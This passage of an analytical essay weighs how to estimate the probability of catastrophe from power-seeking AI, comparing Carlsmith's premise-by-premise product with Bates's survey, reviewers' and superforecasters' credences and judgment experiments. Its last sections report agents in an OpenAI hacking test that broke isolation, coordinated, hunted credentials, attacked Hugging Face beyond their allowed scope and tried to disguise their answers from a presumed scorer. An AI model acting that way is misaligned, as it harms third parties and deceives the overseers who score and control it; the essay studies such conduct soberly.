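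The newcomer shouldn't simply halve what she hears, because the four who stayed may also have learned more than the six who left. Carlsmith's 5% already includes a rough allowance for both doubts, so a reader who lowers it further for the same reasons would count them twice.

### Bates's 1.6%

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates argues that people who multiply credences overlook how uncertain those credences are. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if anyone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

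Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions adapted Carlsmith's premises and assumed that AGI had been invented.

| Claim, assuming the ones above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
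| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it cause a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The experts were more worried, mostly because they were less confident that people could contain a misbehaving system. Bates suspects a selection effect here too, since people who don't find AI worrying rarely take the time to become experts on it.

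Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. For each of the six claims, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random, and then it multiplied the six answers together. The product was below 3% in just over half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

The low results are common because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates took the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. The blogger Scott Alexander explained their idea with a story in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion civilisations or none besides ours. Seeing none would be unsurprising, because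 it has a 50% chance of happening even though the average is five billion.

### Mean or median?

A simpler example shows what is right and wrong in Bates's argument. Suppose six premises must all be true for a catastrophe to happen. The right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The risk depends on how many of these probabilities are 90%.

| Premises that deserve 90% | Chance of this case | Risk in this case | Contribution to the mean |
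|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% | 0.83 points |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 0.55 points |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% | 0.15 points |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% | 0.02 points |
| 2 or fewer | 34.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01 points |

The median risk is 0.07%, so we would probably be living in a very safe world. The mean is 0.5^6, or 1.6%, which is more than 20 times higher. (It matches Bates's figure only by coincidence.) Over half of the mean comes from the worst case, which has only a 1 in 64 chance of being the true one.

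A decision about whether to pay for a precaution should use the mean. To get the probability of catastrophe, we multiply the chance of each case by the risk in that case and add the results, which gives the mean. If 6,400 planets were in this position, about 100 would suffer the catastrophe, but the median would lead us to expect about five. A precaution that removed the risk completely would be worth up to 1.6% of the cost of a catastrophe, but a planner who used the median would refuse to pay more than 0.07%.

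The comparison with aliens fails here because an average of probabilities is itself a probability. If a coin flip determines whether a risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before the flip is 18%. An average of five billion alien civilisations, by contrast, isn't enough to work out the probability that there are none.

Bates's 1.6% is roughly the geometric mean of the odds, not a mean or median of the probabilities. Forecasters sometimes use this method to combine different people's opinions. One converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. One reader showed why this is a bad guide to action. Suppose you win a bet only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which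 averages to 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, you gain $5 on average, but a gambler who believed the 9% would turn it down.

The ordinary mean of Bates's 5,000 products was 9.65%. Bates defended the geometric mean as a summary but cared more about the whole distribution than about either number.

### Whose answers belong together?

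Even 9.65% may be too low, because the simulation mixes answers from different people. A reader of the essay imagined two forecasters. Aida gives 10% to each of six stages, so she puts the risk at one in a million, and Bjorn gives 99% to each, so he puts it at 94%. Someone who thinks either of them could be right about AI in general should average the two totals and say 47%. The simulation would combine some of Aida's answers with some of Bjorn's, and its average would be only 2.6%. Mixing their answers would make sense if their guesses about each stage were unrelated, but people who disagree this consistently probably disagree about something more basic.

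Bates accepted that correlation was the strongest objection to the method, though the correlations in the survey looked fairly weak. Another reader suggested keeping each person's six answers together. When Bates did this, the mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates didn't think an error of this size mattered much when people's estimates differ by factors of ten or more. But 17.3% is higher than the Future Fund's estimate of 15%, so the survey gives no reason to lower that estimate if one uses the mean and keeps each person's answers together.

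The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few people's low answers. When Bates removed the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean of the odds rose to about 7%. It isn't obvious that one should remove these answers, since an unusually low answer may be correct.

Another problem with the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is that we can't infer from disagreement between people how the risk varies between the worlds we might be in. Suppose one respondent says 50% because she thinks the outcome is as random as a coin toss, and another says 50% because he thinks alignment is either almost hopeless or almost trivial. Only the second believes that there are distinct high-risk and low-risk worlds, but the survey records the same answer for both.

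Bates's advice to funders holds up against most of this. If the risk might be very high or very low, finding out which can be very valuable. In the example with six premises, suppose a precaution costs 3% as much as the catastrophe and removes the risk completely. It isn't worth buying at a mean risk of 1.6%. If research could first reveal how many premises deserve a credence of 90%, we would buy the precaution only if five or six did. The expected loss, including the price of the precaution, would fall from 1.6% of a catastrophe to 0.5%. The research would be worth about 1% of a catastrophe, even though it wouldn't make anyone safer by itself. Bates thinks the most useful thing to study is whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take over.

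### Too many routes to disaster

Overestimating small probabilities distorts the result more in a disjunctive argument, where any one of several routes is enough. Suppose there are 30 independent routes to catastrophe and the correct probability for each is 2%. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^30, or 45%. If a forecaster gives each route 10%, which still seems small, she gets 96%.

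The forum writer TFD calls this a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy. TFD thinks people rarely write such calculations down, because the list of routes would be too long. Instead, they say the case for catastrophe is disjunctive, and listeners imagine a large total without checking any of the parts. As with the original fallacy, the form of the argument is fine. The total is too high only if some routes are less likely than the forecaster supposes, or if she counts the same route more than once.

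When only one of the routes can happen, their probabilities should be added, which makes an inflated list easier to spot. Twelve such routes at 10% each would add up to 120%, which is impossible. This check doesn't work for independent routes, because the probability that at least one happens stays below 100% however many are listed.

A shared cause lowers the combined risk from several routes to catastrophe, even if the probability of each route stays the same. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that all ten are impossible if alignment is easy and have a 20% chance each if it is hard, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the total risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or 45%. Assuming independence therefore overestimates the risk here, whereas it underestimates the probability that every premise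 in a chain is true. Soares's suggestion of listing the requirements for survival can also lead to an overestimate if the requirements are treated as independent, since every requirement that might not be met is another route to catastrophe.

### When each error should dominate

A chain of premises is most likely to understate the risk when each premise is well supported and they largely depend on the same fact, or when catastrophe could easily happen even if they are false. It is most likely to overstate the risk when some premise deserves a credence of only a few per cent, or contains several requirements that could each fail for a different reason. A list of routes to catastrophe tends to overstate the risk if the routes are numerous, individually improbable and hard to tell apart, and to understate it if it leaves out important ones.

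Both errors can occur in one estimate, so their sizes matter. In the earlier example where alignment was equally likely to be hard or easy, Carlsmith's total rose from 5.1% to 11% because premises 4 and 5 rose to 84% and 66%. If those two figures are right, the total stays above 5.1% unless the probability of premise 3 is below about 19%. A critic who thinks Carlsmith's estimate is too high would therefore do best to focus on that premise. Someone who thinks 40% is about right for premise 3, and that alignment being hard would make the later premises much more likely, has more reason to think 5% is too low than too high.

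## What do judgment experiments and other forecasters show?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured errors in both directions, using short stories, bets on marbles, and lists of reasons why a car won't start. Many of the errors were large, but none of the tasks was much like estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. More than thirty other forecasters have also assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises, and their answers provide a more direct but much rougher test.

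### Judging a whole chain at once

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, let people choose which of two events to bet on. One was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was only 48% (0.9^7). Most also preferred the single draw to getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red, although the latter had a 52% chance.

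The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of success on one draw and adjust too little for the number of draws. If so, someone who judges Carlsmith's scenario as a whole will tend to overestimate its probability, and multiplying six credences should help. But Bar-Hillel told people what was in the bags, and the draws were independent, so nobody had to judge how likely one event would be if several others had happened. Yudkowsky expects people to go wrong in making that judgment.

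In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) studied the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one experiment, they tested 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second figure should have been lower, since the countries could also suspend relations without an invasion.

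The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine. A story in which companies deploy deceptive AI systems that hack their way out and seize power could likewise make a takeover easier to imagine for anyone who judges the whole story in one step. Carlsmith's method prevents the most obvious form of the error, because a product of probabilities can't be higher than any of the numbers in it. But the error can still occur within a single premise. A reader with a vivid example of deception in mind may give too high a credence to premise 3, on the difficulty of building safe systems.

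### Judging the parts of a list

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system could fail. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people one for a car that won't start, with branches such as the battery and the fuel system and a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures in the last branch. Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Moving those failures to "all other problems" should have raised its share to about 47%, but this group gave it only 14%. Professional mechanics made a similar mistake. People also gave a branch more weight when it was split into two.

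Carlsmith allows a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit his premises. This allowance resembles the last branch of the tree, so the result gives some reason to think the allowance is too small. But the same neglect could also make an estimate of the risk too high, because people could overlook requirements that a premise doesn't spell out and so give that premise too high a credence.

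In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler measured how probability estimates change when a description names more of the possibilities it covers. They asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause.

| Cause of death | Judged as one category | Sum of three separate judgments | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
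| Natural (heart disease, cancer, other) | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural (accident, homicide, other) | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Splitting a category raised its total in both rows. This made the students' estimates more accurate for natural causes but less accurate for unnatural ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a detailed list improves accuracy.

This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to the multiple-stage fallacy. Humanity avoids Carlsmith's scenario if at least one of six premises is false, so stating them separately shows a reader six ways to avoid it instead of one, which should lower her estimate of the risk. A list of 30 routes to catastrophe should raise it. Naming examples of a category does not always raise its judged probability, however. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* that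 naming only unusual examples, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis in place of heart disease and cancer, could lower it.

The students also had a simpler task than Carlsmith. They estimated shares that should add up, whereas his credences are conditional and have to be multiplied. The experiment doesn't measure how well people imagine that several surprising premises have come true.

The experiments on chains and on lists both predict that a person's direct guess about an AI catastrophe will be higher than the product of her six credences. The direct guess could be too high because the story is persuasive, as the chain experiments suggest, or the product could be too low because the list makes survival look easy, as the list experiments suggest. We therefore can't tell from the gap which number to trust.

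### Does splitting a question make the answer more accurate?

When researchers know the right answer to a question, they can test whether breaking it into parts makes people's estimates more accurate. In one problem from the 1970s, J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues asked people how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. Some people guessed the total, while others estimated quantities such as the population and the share of families with a camera, and combined them.

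In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and ran new experiments with 280 people and ten problems. Splitting a question into parts improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme number that people were very unsure about. For other problems, it often made estimates worse.

People are unsure about the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is a reason to split it into parts. But splitting made the film problem easier because most Americans know roughly how many people live in their country. Carlsmith's first two premises may offer a similar advantage, since forecasters know something about technical trends and what companies will pay for. There is no clear reason to think anyone knows the probability of premise 5, that power-seeking disempowers almost all of humanity once it has caused $1 trillion of damage, better than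 the probability of the catastrophe itself.

### Twelve reviewers and their credences

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own credences. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) contains twelve of the reviews, including two that he added in 2022 and 2023. The reviewers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers, and most of the others work on AI or on forecasting it. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer in an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

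The survey asked reviewers only for rough probabilities for "imprecisely operationalized claims" and a loose sense of what they thought (Aschenbrenner 2021, *Alignment report reviewer questions*). In the table, the product is of each person's six credences, and the last column gives the overall probability that the person stated. Soares's six credences come from his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, but his overall figure refers to the three-premise version.

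| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Safe ones much harder | 4. Over $1 trillion damage | 5. Humanity loses power | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
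| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% (first five) | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
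| Computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | none | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Seven of the twelve reviewers gave a lower overall probability than Carlsmith, and five gave a higher one. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so this split is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The reviews do show that a six-premise format allows almost any answer, since the highest overall probability is more than three million times the lowest.

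Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because of premises 3 and 5. Changing only those two credences to Carlsmith's 40% would raise his answer from 0.00002% to 0.7%. Some readers found his numbers ridiculous. One of them rightly conceded in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that extreme credences aren't wrong in principle, because when there are millions of distinct possibilities, most must be very improbable. But premise 3 is not one narrow possibility among millions, so a credence of 0.1% in it requires strong positive reasons to expect safe systems to be about as easy to build as tempting unsafe ones.

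Some of the disagreements are about AI rather than how to use probabilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave premise 5 a probability of only 20% because he expects many powerful AI systems to keep each other in check, as competition does with countries and large companies. He thinks the pessimistic scenario requires either a sudden leap by one system or a great many systems that deceive people in the same way for years. Carlsmith repeated his point that many competing systems could still disempower people between them. He added that many systems might fail together because, if nobody has worked out how to align them, every company will be building misaligned ones.

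### Products and direct estimates

Most reviewers seem to have calculated their overall figure from their credences, so comparing the last two columns of the table probably doesn't test the method. Of the ten who gave credences for all six premises, eight stated a total within a percentage point of the product. Lifland wrote out the multiplication in his review. He separately put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%, but that includes routes outside the six premises, so the gap between this estimate and his product isn't evidence of bias.

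Daniel Kokotajlo's stated risk is about one and a half times the product of his probabilities. He explained in a comment that his real view was more pessimistic for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares also thought his own numbers came out too low. Both men already believed in the fallacy and adjusted for it, so the gaps reflect their opinion of the method and aren't independent evidence of the fallacy.

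Ben Garfinkel's testimony is better evidence, since he is sceptical of several parts of the argument. He was surprised that his credences multiplied to 0.4%, and said he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent" at the time, which is about five times as high. He was sympathetic to the idea that so many premises had biased his answer downwards, even if the argument really does require all of them. But a direct guess of 2% could equally be the mistake that Bar-Hillel's subjects made with the marbles. His review doesn't settle whether the direct guess or the multiplied figure is better.

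In Bates's survey, too, the average direct estimate was higher than the product of the average answers, but the gap was much smaller than Garfinkel's.

### Twenty-one superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about the near future. Twenty-one of them reviewed the report and answered on their own in 2022, and the company classed ten of them as AI experts. They and other superforecasters then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where everyone could revise their answers until May 2023. Carlsmith (2023) reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

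| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone (median) | After discussion (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
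| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

After discussion, the superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their lower overall estimate comes from the last three premises, where their medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Part of that difference has little to do with forecasting, since Carlsmith considers premise 6 substantially a question of ethics. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise their product of all six from 0.2% to 0.5%.

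Their overall estimate was a third of the product of their medians before discussion and about five times the product afterward, so the later result doesn't prove that multiplying understates the risk. The product of the medians can differ from the product of most people's own answers, because different people can give the middle answer to each question. Suppose three people answer two questions, giving 100% and 20%, 20% and 100%, and 20% and 20%. Both medians are 20%, which multiply to 4%, but two of the three people have a product of 20%.

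It is better to compare each superforecaster's product with the same person's overall answer. Seventeen of the 21 gave answers exact enough for this. For 13 of them, the two figures are about the same. One gave an overall probability of 12% although the six credences multiply to 16%, and another gave 5% where they multiply to 2.8%. The remaining two differ enormously:

| Superforecaster | Six credences, in order | Product | Stated overall |
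|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5%, 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15%, 10% | 0.4% | 15% |

These answers are inconsistent. The probability that all six premises are true can't be higher than the credence in any one of them given the earlier ones, but expert 9 gave 10% for premise 6 and 15% overall. The two experts may have had other kinds of AI catastrophe in mind when they gave the overall figure, or they may have ignored the conditions when they gave credences in the premises. Expert 4's last three answers, 7%, 5% and 6%, look very much like unconditional probabilities of a disaster, a loss of power and a catastrophe. If they are, the 5% is the figure to believe, and multiplying understates this expert's view by a factor of about 700.

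Good Judgment's survey also asked all respondents whether the product of their six credences differed from the probability they would otherwise have given, and explained why the multi-premise structure might push it down. The question is sensible, but respondents answered it after working through the premises and being told the expected direction of the bias. A cleaner test would ask one random group for the overall probability and another for the six credences.

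The superforecasters also answered two simpler questions. They gave a 40% chance that AGI exists by 2070, and if it does, a 6% chance that loss of control over it leads to existential catastrophe by 2200. Those multiply to 2.4%, more than twice their answer for Carlsmith's scenario. But allowing another 130 years for the catastrophe should raise the figure, and AGI is not the same as an APS system. The number of stages may therefore explain little or none of the difference.

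Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, because the written arguments hadn't moved him much and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. But he acknowledged that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. He also suspected that successful forecasters may be best at deciding how much weight each consideration deserves, a skill that wouldn't necessarily show in their written arguments.

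### Did splitting the question bring people closer together?

The Forecasting Research Institute has studied similar disagreements. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the institute's 2022 tournament, in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and the median superforecaster gave 1%. One participant later commented on Carlsmith's post that there had been hardly any arguing, at least in their group.

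For a follow-up in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. The participants read, made forecasts and talked to each other for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

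The two groups barely converged: the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because a sceptic had persuaded them. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. This definition excludes futures in which people live comfortably under permanent AI control, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's.

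Participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds the most. Most of these could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

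Splitting the question helped locate the disagreement much more than it helped reduce it. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They gave fairly similar probabilities for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Both groups expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics in 2450 and the concerned group in 2045.

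The groups also disagreed about how much weight to give theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned participants gave them more weight, while the sceptics doubted that they help anyone predict the future. The sceptics get some support from the analysts who rated a diplomatic crisis as more likely when the scenario also included a war in Poland. But distrusting an argument for catastrophe doesn't by itself justify an estimate as low as 0.12%. Many of the sceptics regarded their own estimates as worryingly high.

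A different way to divide the problem avoids the product altogether. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. The events in such a tree are signs and not requirements, so extinction remains possible whether or not each one happens. For a single event, the overall probability is an average:

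P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction given event) + P(no event) × P(extinction given no event)

Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance and would put the risk at 30% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. Her overall probability should be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. Adding another event to the tree doesn't automatically lower this number, whereas adding a premise to a chain tends to lower the result. She still has to imagine how she would react to events that haven't happened, so the tree removes only one of the problems Yudkowsky identified.

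Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the answer to each question. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and meet an ineffectual response, but its answer would provide only about 6% of the information they would get from being told whether AI would cause extinction. McCaslin and colleagues also found weak evidence that the two camps want to know different things. Superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while experts were more interested in whether researchers had succeeded in aligning advanced systems. A result that reassured one camp might therefore barely change the other's estimate.

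## How should the estimate change as early premises come true?

Carlsmith's first two premises are that APS systems become feasible by 2070 and that people have strong incentives to build them. If we learn that both are true and change nothing else, the first two numbers in his product become 1, and the other four give:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%

Anyone who accepted the 5.1% in 2021 was already committed to this increase. Carlsmith's figures gave a 52% chance that both premises would turn out true, leaving a risk of 9.9%, and a 48% chance that at least one would fail, leaving no risk from this scenario. The average of these two risks, weighted by their probabilities, is 5.1%, so the near doubling doesn't mean that he underestimated anything.

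But when a premise comes true, we also learn when and how it did, which is evidence about the premises that follow. Suppose a reader assigns premise 3, on the difficulty of building safe systems, a probability of 50% if APS systems arrive before 2040, because developers would have had little time to prepare, and 30% if they arrive later. She thinks the two cases are equally likely, so she starts with Carlsmith's 40%. If the systems arrive in 2030, she should use 50%, and her estimate of the risk becomes 12.4%.

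Another reader could adjust those figures in the opposite direction. Carlsmith notes that the timing affects how much we can learn from present-day systems about dangerous future ones. If APS systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble systems that researchers have already studied, and so might be easier to align. If this reader lowers premise 3 from 40% to 30%, the risk is 7.4%. Premise 3 alone would have to fall to about 21% to cancel the effect of the first two premises coming true. Early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 in which a disaster could happen, so even this reader might raise the probabilities of premises 4 and 5.

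### Do APS systems exist yet?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports these figures. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research produced it after six days at OpenAI. One of the three was Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting model Carlsmith had drawn on for premise 1.

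The agents seem to meet Carlsmith's definition of a planner, which allows for systems that pursue an objective only once somebody gives them a task. Many of the July agents ran for days. They divided large projects among themselves, tested hypotheses, and passed on their notes when their time was running out.

They also showed a good deal of strategic awareness by looking for credentials and internet access, which they expected to be useful. But they badly misjudged their own situation. After working out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, they spent days trying to disguise their method because they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI had never set up such a check. This is weak evidence that they fell short of human understanding, because they had got the idea of a scorer from the published paper about the test, and a person might have made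 the same mistake.

The best argument that APS systems don't exist yet is that current agents lack advanced capability. The definition requires a system to outperform the best humans at something like hacking or scientific research, and to automate the work almost completely. Breaking into a company doesn't meet that standard, because human hackers do it too, and METR didn't compare the agents with the best of them. An agent that can run for days may still be unable to reliably finish work that would take a skilled person days. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

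METR's own experience supports this doubt. It used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, to analyse the transcripts, and found their judgment and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. But METR also says people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. Carlsmith's definition doesn't specify whether a system that does worse work much faster outperforms the best humans. It does allow an APS system to consist of many smaller systems, and METR thinks the July agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

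Carlsmith set this threshold low on purpose. He warned that it includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and said he would prefer a threshold of machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people. The systems of 2026 could therefore just qualify without being able to disempower humanity. Premises 4 and 5 also cover the stronger systems that might follow by 2070.

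Whether today's systems qualify makes little difference to the overall estimate. Premise 1 is about what will be feasible by 2070, so a reader who thinks no current system qualifies could still give it 95%. If she also gives premise 2 95%, the total is 8.9%, only a percentage point lower than if both premises were certain.

### Are there strong incentives to build them?

In 2021, Carlsmith gave several reasons why companies might do without APS systems. Specialised programs might be enough, the dangers might deter companies, and some developers might worry about the moral status of systems that plan and understand their situation. He also thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, and that this might indicate what would be economically important later.

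That clue now suggests the opposite. OpenAI has released a model that can direct large groups of subordinate agents, and METR's investigation is a small example of why people want one. METR had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it had agents read them, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. It did so even though copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers and METR could not rule out that the agents were lying. Carlsmith's example of people using dangerous chimpanzees to design vaccines now seems less fanciful.

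The example is also relevant to premise 3, which requires unsafe systems to be tempting to use, but it doesn't show that they are much easier to build than safe ones. The remaining doubt about premise 2 is whether the most profitable agents will outperform the best humans and understand what they could do with power, or whether more limited agents will be good enough.

### From no examples to a disputed one

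Three years before the attack, there was very little direct evidence for the later premises. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) searched the literature, compiled a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI. The only public examples she found of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems were some demonstrations in toy environments. Language models had expressed a desire for power, but they might have been imitating text from their training data.

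The evidence was much stronger for specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as written without achieving what the designers wanted. Hadshar describes a healthcare program that predicted patients' future costs as a measure of how sick they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients, it rated them as less sick than white patients with fewer chronic illnesses. She also cites an experiment in which researchers specified the goal badly and more capable agents departed further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly.

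Hadshar found only demonstrations of systems learning the wrong goal despite a correct objective, and none of them were harmful. She points out that a badly wrong goal often makes a system bad at its job. A program that learned to call tumours malignant when there was a ruler in the photograph would fail on more varied images, so people would be unlikely to deploy it. This counts against premise 3, which requires flawed systems that people would still want to use.

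Hadshar called the overall evidence concerning but inconclusive. The lack of examples of power-seeking might have meant that it would not be a problem, or only that systems in 2023 were not goal-directed enough to show it. If the July attack was an example of power-seeking, it makes the second explanation more plausible.

### What did the agents want?

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that it would accept the answers they already had. The first reports had suggested a fairly ordinary kind of cheating, with Fortune (2026) reporting in late July, a month before METR's conclusion, that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

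METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Counting secondary motives, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. METR didn't check these classifications carefully, and it warns that the classifying model often accepted an attacker's point of view uncritically.

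Carlsmith defines power as, roughly, whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. Credentials and control of other people's computers fit that description, and the agents sought them to get a passing score. Their instructions allowed only one method of completing each task, and METR found that they often recognised the attack was out of scope. This is misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, though it was small in scale and closely tied to the task. One of the main coordinators apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no sign that its systems would help with the test.

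OpenAI's test also gave the agents unusual motives and opportunities. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended method, which gave many agents a reason to look for a way to cheat. OpenAI had deliberately turned off filters that would probably have blocked much of the attack, and had connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared system that was not designed to keep users apart. The agents were already trying to hack something, so attacking the wrong target was a smaller step than it would be for a system that manages a company's accounts.

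I would not dismiss the attack on those grounds, however.

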